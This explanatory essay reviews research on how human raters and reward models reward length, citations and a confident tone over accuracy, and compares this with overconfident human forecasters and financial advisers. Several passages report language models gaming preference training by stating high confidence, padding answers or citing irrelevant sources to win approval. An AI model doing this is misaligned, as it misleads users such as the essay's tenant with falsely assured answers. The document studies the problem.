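Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used planted errors to test whether style can outweigh correctness when people have to choose between them, which none of the evidence above shows. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answers to 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some versions contained factual errors, some contained spelling or grammatical mistakes, and half were about 50 words long instead of 100. In the United States, 377 crowd workers compared the versions in pairs. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

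| Version | Crowd workers' Elo score | Experts' Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

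Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while adding about three major errors to a full-length answer lowered it by only 66. Some of these errors were absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

The crowd workers still preferred correct answers when everything else was equal. A lead of 66 points means the correct answer would win about 59% of the time against the one with major errors, counting ties as half a win. The answer with major errors led the one with bad grammar by only ten points, which is close to an even split. A 50-word answer also gives the reader less information than a 100-word one, so preferring the longer answer isn't purely about style.

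The experts ranked the answers with major errors well below both the short and the ungrammatical ones. But they scored a long answer with a minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, above a short correct answer. The tenant's wrong deadline is this kind of minor error. The experts' scores are rough, though, because they come from only 200 comparisons spread over 12 versions.

The crowd workers may also not have read very carefully. Their verdicts agreed with the experts' barely more often than chance. Random clicking would pull all the scores towards 1000 and make every preference look weaker than it was, but it wouldn't by itself put short correct answers below long wrong ones.

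Wu and Aji planted their errors deliberately, but *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports a gap between style and accuracy that arose during training. Researchers trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to reproduce its abilities cheaply. Crowd workers rated the models highly, but on standard tests they seemed no better than before. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT most broadly did not improve on a test of factual questions, and some did worse. As the researchers added more of ChatGPT's answers, the models' style came closer to ChatGPT's.

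This is good evidence that a model can imitate a better model's style without gaining its knowledge. It doesn't show that training on people's ratings has the same effect, because these models learned by copying answers. Both experiments also date from 2023, when some crowd workers might have been seeing fluent AI answers for the first time.

### Citations in search answers

A citation should make an answer easier to check, but it can also reassure a reader who never opens it. The Search Arena study by Miroyan et al., presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, measured how citations and other features relate to votes. Its data include 12,652 votes that Arena's visitors cast on 13 AI systems that search the web, between March and May 2025.

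To measure the influence of each feature, Miroyan et al. extended the Bradley–Terry model by adding a term for each feature to the difference between the two systems' scores, a − b:

log odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ × (A's feature − B's feature)

The researchers normalise the feature difference, which puts features such as words and citations on comparable scales. They fit the model to the votes to estimate γ (gamma), the change in log odds for each normalised unit. Raising e to the power γ gives the multiplier for the odds. For length, γ is 0.334, so an answer one normalised unit longer has its odds of winning multiplied by about 1.40.

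| Feature | Coefficient γ | Odds multiplied by | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 1.40 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 1.23 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 1.31 | 57% |

Supporting and irrelevant citations have almost the same coefficient, which suggests that voters didn't distinguish between them. The tenant's answer cites a section of the housing code that covers something else, which would count as an irrelevant citation. But the coefficients are per normalised unit, not per citation. If the number of irrelevant citations varies less from answer to answer, a unit contains fewer of them, and each would have a larger association with votes than each supporting one.

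The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations also come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, because checking the cited pages with a language model was expensive. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes, either because voters noticed some of them or because there were too few to measure.

The researchers emphasise that all these results are correlations. Answers with many citations may rest on more thorough searches, and voters may have preferred them for that reason. One system won 63.9% of its battles when it drew on more search results and 57.6% when it drew on fewer. An irrelevant citation can accompany a true claim, so voters who overlooked the mismatch weren't necessarily choosing false answers. An experiment could show whether the relevance of citations affects votes by swapping good citations for irrelevant ones in otherwise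 identical answers.

Voters rewarded length less on questions that asked for a specific fact. These questions made up about a fifth of the total, and their coefficient for length was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. People apparently have less use for a long answer when they want a fact, such as when a museum opens, than when they want advice, such as which laptop to buy. If voters preferred longer answers regardless of the question, the coefficients would more likely have been similar.

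### How style control works

The same equation can correct a leaderboard for style. Arena's style control estimates the systems' scores and the effects of length and formatting together, then ranks the systems by their scores alone. The resulting ranking estimates how the systems would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of the battles in which A's answer is one unit longer. The log odds are ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. If γ for length is 0.334, as in the search votes, length accounts for 0.334 of this, and the remaining 0.51 or so is the difference between the models' scores. With answers of equal length, A would win about 63% of the time. On the Elo scale, A's lead shrinks from about 147 points to about 89.

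Estimating γ requires answers of varying length. In this example, A would win 70% of battles when its answer is one unit longer, 63% when the lengths are equal and 54% when its answer is one unit shorter. The differences between these figures show the effect of length. If A's answers were always one unit longer and no other models took part, nobody could tell from the votes whether A won because its answers were better or because they were longer.

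AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares a system's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what the system's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the reference model's. This removes an easy way to climb the ranking, since developers can raise their ordinary win rate by making answers longer.

### When length and structure help

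Style control treats everything that correlates with length as style. But longer answers often contain more useful information, and a numbered list is usually the best way to present steps. For example, an answer that gives a tenant the right deadline is more useful if it also tells her how to write to her landlord and what evidence to keep. A leaderboard that removed the whole effect of length would give the model no credit for that extra help.

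In the worked example, suppose half the effect of length comes from useful detail and half from padding that looks impressive. A fair correction would then remove only 0.167 from the log odds, leaving A with a 66% chance of winning instead of 63%. The votes can't show how to divide the effect, because a voter who likes useful detail and a voter who likes padding both choose the longer answer. A corrected ranking is therefore best read alongside the uncorrected one. If a model's lead disappears after the correction, someone needs to read its answers to find out whether the extra length was useful.

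Overcorrection also happens in reward models. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to stop favouring lists, the models' disagreement with people about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already favoured lists about as much as people did.

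Balancing the data worked better on Stack Exchange. A language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 under standard training, and the language-model judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. Perhaps the technical answers gave the reward model other features to learn from once length stopped being informative.

Fein and colleagues propose a narrower goal than making reward models indifferent to length. They hold correctness fixed and ask whether wordiness alone can make a reward model choose a wrong answer over a right one. Longer answers can still score higher where they are more useful. This test is easiest to apply in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can verify which answer is right, and harder to apply to legal advice or recommendations.

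When no answer is clearly right, researchers can test reward models on cases where people chose against a cue such as length. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test built from 1,000 pairs of Arena answers in which the voter chose the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favours length would get every pair wrong. But a high score means little unless the model also does well on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, because a model that always picks the shorter answer would get every pair right.

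## What readers infer from a confident tone

A confident tone is also a surface cue, but people expect it, unlike bullet points, to indicate something about accuracy. Whether it does depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse.

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, so researchers can often work out how much probability it gives each possible answer. Suppose the tenant's chatbot gives 30 days a probability of 45% and 21 days 35%. The 45% is the model's *internal probability* for its answer. Its *expressed confidence* is how certain its wording sounds, and "the limit is 30 days" sounds nearly certain. The tenant's *inferred confidence* is how likely she thinks the answer is to be right after reading it, perhaps 90%. A model with well-calibrated internal probabilities can still mislead her if its wording doesn't reflect them.

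### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare hypothetical financial advisers who estimated the chance that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer an adviser with extreme, overconfident estimates to a more moderate and better-calibrated one, and to assume that the overconfident adviser knew more. This habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge is called the *confidence heuristic*.

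The habit is sensible when speakers pay for being wrong. Suppose a mechanic who says "it's definitely the alternator" gains $10 of future business if he is right and loses $40 if he is wrong, while saying "it might be the alternator" gains and loses nothing. If his chance of being right is p, confidence pays when

10p > 40(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 0.8. As long as the mechanic judges his own chances correctly, a customer can take a confident diagnosis as at least 80% likely to be right. But if customers never discover mistakes, the $40 penalty disappears. Confidence then pays however weak the diagnosis, and it tells the customer nothing.

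The tenant's thumbs-up is like the second case. She rates the answer before she learns whether the limit was right, so she can't mark it down for false confidence unless she already suspects it.

People also infer confidence from signs other than words, such as speed. In research by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, participants watched humans or AI systems make decisions and reported how confident each seemed. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants thought both were more confident when they answered quickly, even when that inference was unjustified. A person's hesitation may well reveal doubt, but a chatbot can be slow because its servers are busy.

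### Tone and explanations in AI answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

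| Tone | Marked factually wrong by crowd workers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. That could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd workers reported more.

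The researchers' figures are rough. Some of their 300 answers varied in complexity instead of tone, so each row rests on about 60 answers at most, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The crowd workers' figures come from a larger sample, but the table doesn't give a false positive rate, because the answers the workers marked as wrong may not have been the ones that were wrong.

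A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers, and these ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assured, so the correlation alone doesn't show that people liked the tone.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared readers' estimates of the chance that a model's answer was right with the model's internal probabilities. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

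The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the curve between 0.75 and 0.78 (guessing gives 0.5). People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low internal probabilities, and the models got only 50% to 55% of the exam questions right. Someone used to a chatbot doing better on everyday questions could reasonably have expected a higher score. That would explain why readers overestimated the models overall, but not why they were so poor at picking out the wrong answers.

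In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers' estimates of the chance that an answer was right rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Both figures are probably so low because, in this experiment, the model's stated certainty was unrelated to its chance of being right.

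Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. Readers of these responses were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a re-analysis, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot built to word its answers this way would have the same effect, but it suggests that wording that matches the model's confidence can convey that confidence to readers.

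However, it didn't improve participants' answers to the exam questions. Participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They had become better at recognising a doubtful answer but had no better answer to replace it with. The tenant, by contrast, could call a tenants' advice line, and might do so if the chatbot expressed uncertainty.

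*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people following fewer of the AI's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

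Chatbot answers rarely included expressions of doubt in 2023. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic on exam questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers included any expression of certainty or doubt. When the researchers asked for such expressions, the models used confident ones more often than doubtful ones. Just 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the doubtful ones, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy but was far too confident.

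Readers treat an answer that doesn't mention confidence much like one that claims certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings such as "It's" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain it's", but on doubtful openings only about 10% of the time. The tenant's chatbot could therefore sound confident about the 30 days without ever claiming to be sure.

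### When confidence costs credibility

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people do not simply dislike uncertainty, which suggests that an honest hedge may not always lower users' approval of a model. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports result, and judged the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, they picked one who gave uncertain advice more often than one who gave certain advice.

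People therefore seem to want an adviser who is self-assured but acknowledges that the future is uncertain. "There's a 70% chance of rain" sounds more competent than "I don't really know, maybe rain." The finding may not extend to settled facts. Nobody can be sure who will win a match, but an adviser can look up the deposit limit, and being only 70% sure of it suggests that they haven't.

In the medical experiment, first-person doubt protected readers from wrong answers, but it resembles the "not sure" that lowered people's opinion of advisers. The two studies used different tasks, so this may not hold in general, but a developer who chose wording by its approval ratings might drop the warnings that work best.

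Confidence can also backfire. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses, some of whom turned out to have made a mistake in their testimony. The mistake hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it than when they had expressed doubt. After an error, the less confident witness could seem more credible overall.

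Overconfidence helped the advisers in Price and Stone's study but hurt the witnesses in Tenney's. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested a likely reason for the difference. In their first study, people learned how accurate the advisers were and gave low credibility ratings to those who had been confident and wrong. In the second, information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in paying to see that adviser's record.

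So the effect of false confidence depends largely on whether listeners find out whether the answer was right, and a confident tone makes them less inclined to check. A programmer whose code crashes learns within seconds that a confident answer was wrong, but the tenant may not know for weeks.

Even immediate feedback doesn't fully stop people from relying on confident wrong answers. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of the capital-city game, this time showing them the assistant's full answers and the result after each round. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. For one group, five of the assistant's confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. This group still relied on 73% of the wrong confident answers.

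Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but it was a reasonable way to play. About 66% of the confident answers in those rounds were right, so relying on one earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, compared with zero for looking it up. The effect on later rounds is more worrying. After the confident errors stopped, this group made the right choice 86% of the time, while a group whose assistant had been well calibrated throughout averaged 97%. People whose assistant had at first been underconfident recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth of participants to screen out careless ones.

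### What preference training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that preference training damages calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report measures *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% right, and gives 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.007 before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, and 0.074 afterwards.

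That result is about one 2023 model's internal probabilities, which users don't see. Post-training also involves more than human preferences, so the report can't show how much of the damage those preferences caused.

Expressed confidence matters to users, and reward models also favor it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores, such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" out of 10, to copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the answer was the worse one in a pair and low confidence would have been more appropriate. A language model trained against such a reward model could raise its score just by stating high confidence.

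It is less clear whether this made the trained models less calibrated. Leng and colleagues write that standard RLHF worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. For models based on Llama 3 8B, the calibration error of stated confidence fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. For models based on Mistral 7B, it rose in five of the six tests where the model answered without reasoning first, though never by more than two percentage points.

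A model's calibration error can fall even when its stated confidence rises. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, training raised the Llama model's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence is roughly its accuracy plus the error, or 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. In that case, the calibration error fell because more of the model's answers were correct.

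Leng and colleagues also tried to correct the reward. One of their methods removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what is left and then calculates

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Stated confidence here runs from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the recent average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores one point below, the same confidence subtracts 0.8, and the model would have earned a higher reward by stating lower confidence.

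On common-sense questions, this method cut the Llama model's calibration error from 0.173 under standard RLHF to 0.046, with no loss of accuracy. But the area under the curve barely moved, from 0.582 to 0.584, so the model's confidence scores were closer to its accuracy on average but no better at showing which answers were wrong. The method also relies on the reward model's score instead of checking whether answers are correct. If the reward model gives a high score to a polished wrong answer, the method will reward the Llama model for being confident about it.

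Zhou and colleagues searched the comparison data behind one public reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the answers that won comparisons and 5.02% of those that lost. Strong expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the losing answers, appearing in 2.95% of them against 2.72% of the winning ones. Raters seem to have favoured plain statements, which readers take as confident anyway.

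The reward model trained on such data gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 2.68-point gap between confident and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the confident one about 94% of the time. That is a far stronger preference than the raters showed, much as reward models exaggerated people's mild preference for length. However, the researchers scored openings such as "I think it's" without an answer attached, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

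Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Early models in the GPT-3 family expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good, but those models differed from it in many other ways.

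Newer models' stated confidence is still a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, internal probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68. Stated confidence was considerably better at predicting whether the model would give its answer than whether the answer was right, and the same pattern appeared in four reasoning models.

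On one set of hard exam questions, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time, although none of the four models got even half of those questions right. Kumaran didn't compare models before and after preference training, so the study can't show that approval caused the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be an explanation that supports it, regardless of what people prefer.

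Better wording also can't convey more than the model's internal signals contain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model whose confidence is well calibrated but only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. A chatbot that hedged those answers instead would often tell the tenant it was unsure of a limit it had stated correctly.

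## Why markets reward overconfident human experts

Psychologists and economists have studied how admitting doubt affects human advisers' careers. Clients may hire whoever sounds surest, and advisers who notice this may start to sound surer. Someone who makes extreme predictions may also become famous when one comes true.

### Advisers competing for clients

Wake Forest University (2001) reports that two thirds of the students in Price and Stone's study of stock advisers would have hired the overconfident adviser. But the advisers were hypothetical, so they couldn't react to being chosen or turned down.

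Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied how advisers sell their advice. In their first experiment, several advisers competed for sales. In the second, each adviser was paired with a customer. The advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a third experiment, competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

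Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a repost of a New Scientist report, describes what seems to be an early version of this work. People guessed weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they saw how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when guessers could only accept or decline a single adviser's advice.

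Advisers who compete for customers can lose them to anyone who sounds slightly surer, whereas an adviser without rivals only has to seem better than no advice at all. Suppose two mechanics are each right 70% of the time, and customers always pick the one who claims the higher figure. If one admits to 70% and the other claims 75%, the second gets all the business. The first can win it back by claiming 80%, though both are still right only 70% of the time.

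In the later rounds, the guessers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence was stronger, so feedback reduced the reward for overconfidence without removing it. Van Zant (2021) uses the term "strategic overconfidence" for advisers purposely showing more overconfidence than people making private decisions do. But overconfidence doesn't have to be deliberate to be rewarded, because an adviser who sincerely overrates himself would win the same customers.

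In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. Reflective people may distrust confidence only about things nobody can be certain of. If so, a reflective tenant would doubt a lawyer who guaranteed a win in court, but not one who confidently gave her the wrong deadline.

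### Tetlock's political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts in politics, academia, business and journalism over almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. The outcomes might be GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the total at 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000 predictions, probably because it counts the three ratings separately.

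On the whole, the experts forecast poorly. They overestimated the probability of change. Neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made a clear difference to their accuracy. But the experts did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* and that commentators rarely mention. So people who ask an expert may still get a better forecast than they could make themselves.

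The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought, not in whether they were liberal or conservative, optimists or pessimists. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the essayist Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many things and weigh competing views. The foxes were more accurate. Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* describes hedgehogs as dismissing opposing views and expressing supreme confidence in their forecasts.

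The book also reports that more overconfident experts tend to be more prominent in the media, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. Prominent experts may be no less accurate than others and only claim more certainty. The correlation also doesn't show whether producers prefer confident guests or whether appearing on television makes people more confident. Tetlock thinks the media encourage overconfidence. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, he advises experts who want a lot of media attention not to be diffident.

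In the same interview, he recalls that the very best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. After her defeat, the 70% looked wiser. But if an event really has a 70% chance, the expert who says 95% will usually look better. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows why:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

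Consider an event with a 70% chance of happening, and a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the penalty is 0.09 for saying 70% and only 0.0025 for saying 95%. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.49 and about 0.90. The overconfident expert who says 95% gets the better score seven times out of ten, although her average penalty is higher, at 0.27 against 0.21. Viewers who remember one or two of her forecasts will probably be impressed.

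### Famous for one correct prediction

An expert can become famous faster by correctly predicting something that almost nobody else expects. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a prediction may be a sign of poor judgment. Forecasters who overreact to weak evidence often predict extreme events, so when one happens, they are likely to be among the few who predicted it.

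In an invented example, 100 forecasters, half of them cautious and half excitable, predict each year whether the market will crash. It crashes one year in 20.

| | Cautious | Excitable |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of predicting a crash in a crash year | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of predicting a crash in a normal year | 1% | 30% |
| Forecasters who predict the crash when it comes | 10 | 30 |
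| Wrong forecasts per person in 20 years | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Share of crash predictions that come true | 51% | 10% |

When the crash comes, 40 people can claim to have predicted it, and 30 of them are excitable. An investor who hires one of these 40 at random can expect about 4.8 wrong forecasts over the next 20 years, compared with about 2.7 if she hires one of the 60 who missed the crash.

The excitable forecasters in this example are both bolder and worse at reading the evidence. They are only twice as likely to predict a crash in a crash year as in a normal year, while the cautious ones are 20 times as likely. If both groups read the evidence equally well, predicting the crash would show only that a forecaster had a lower threshold for predicting one. Counting errors also gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed crash, but an investor who could be ruined by a crash might sensibly prefer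 the excitable forecaster, who predicts 60% of them.

Two laboratory experiments in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* fit the theory, as do professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The forecasters who had a big success by going against the crowd had the worst records overall. But that is only 12 rounds of forecasts, which is a short record for judging anyone's skill.

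A reputation can also grow as people pass it on. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes an experiment in which one group of participants rated some advisers too optimistically, and a second group who saw those ratings became even more optimistic. The researchers had thought the ratings might make the second group more realistic.

### Exaggerating and herding

Standing out isn't always the best way to build a reputation. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares a situation in which forecasters exaggerate with one in which they have reason to stay close to the consensus.

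The first is a contest in which only the winner gets a prize. In a simplified version, ten forecasters compete for $1,000, and those who name the right outcome split it equally. Nine of them name the likeliest outcome, which has a 70% chance. If the tenth agrees with them, she can expect 0.7 × $100, or $70. If she alone names an outcome with a 20% chance, she can expect 0.2 × $1,000, or $200, so she does better by making a forecast she thinks is probably wrong.

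In the second situation, clients judge each forecaster separately and want to know how good her information is. Suppose an economist's clients all expect inflation of 2%, but her own research points to 6%. She trusts her research and their expectation equally, so her honest forecast is 4%. If she forecasts 4% and clients assume she is honest, they can work out that her research pointed to 6%, and they will later judge that research by how close 6% was to the actual rate. But she expects a rate of about 4%, so she wants them to think her research pointed to 4%. She can give that impression by forecasting 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%.

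Once clients realise that forecasters do this, they correct for it, and it stops working. But they also can no longer take exact figures at face value. In the model, forecasters end up giving only rough forecasts, such as "higher than expected", which are vague but not biased.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported their information truthfully more often when the outcome was more uncertain, and when those judging them assumed that everyone was truthful. They also found two patterns that the standard theory doesn't predict, so it is at best incomplete.

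Evidence from finance suggests that analysts face pressure to herd. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of forecasts far from the consensus, even when they were no less accurate. But an analyst who repeats the consensus can still sound completely sure of it.

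### Careers and fees in finance

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) studied what helps an analyst's career, using earnings forecasts from about 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked analysts' moves between less prestigious houses and famous ones such as Goldman Sachs.

Accuracy and optimism both helped analysts' careers. Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down the hierarchy, and extremely accurate ones were about 52% more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast higher earnings than the consensus were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. These percentages are relative, so if two in 100 analysts would otherwise move up in a year (an invented rate), a 90% increase would make it just under four.

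Hong and Kubik suggest that brokerage houses value optimists because they help promote stocks, which brings in investment banking business and trading commissions. When an analyst's house was helping a company sell shares, accuracy had less effect, and optimism more, on whether the analyst moved down to a less prestigious one. Accuracy also mattered less between 1996 and 2000, during the technology stock boom. In an often-told case from that time, Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models, and hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow companies' optimistic projections. After the stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, the firm assigned him to cover Microsoft, a coveted job.

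These results concern optimism, which differs from overconfidence because an analyst can forecast high earnings and still admit to being unsure. The study also can't rule out that optimists had other qualities the houses wanted. But it shows that analysts can be rewarded for more than accuracy even when anyone can check their forecasts against published earnings. An analyst's employer may profit from optimism whether or not it proves justified.

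Financial advisers to the public have conflicts of interest too. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to advisers, posing as clients. Some auditors' portfolios reflected mistakes that were profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others ran counter to the advisers' interests, such as index funds with very low fees. The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio.

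Besides telling clients what they wanted to hear, the advisers talked them out of good portfolios. The study is strong evidence that advisers follow their own financial interests, but it didn't measure how confident they sounded. Schoar does connect the two problems in a statement published by Democrats on the House Oversight Committee. She argues that poorly informed customers make it hard for honest advisers to compete, because less scrupulous ones can attract clients with exaggerated claims.

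### When overconfidence stops paying

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts. They get a clear result within hours and make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year.

Stock analysts also learn how their forecasts turn out but remain overconfident. Fordham Now's *How Over-Confident Are Financial Analysts* reports "strong and persistent" overconfidence in more than 200,000 annual earnings forecasts by over 6,000 analysts. David Budescu, who led the research, points out that earnings are much harder to predict than the weather one to three days ahead.

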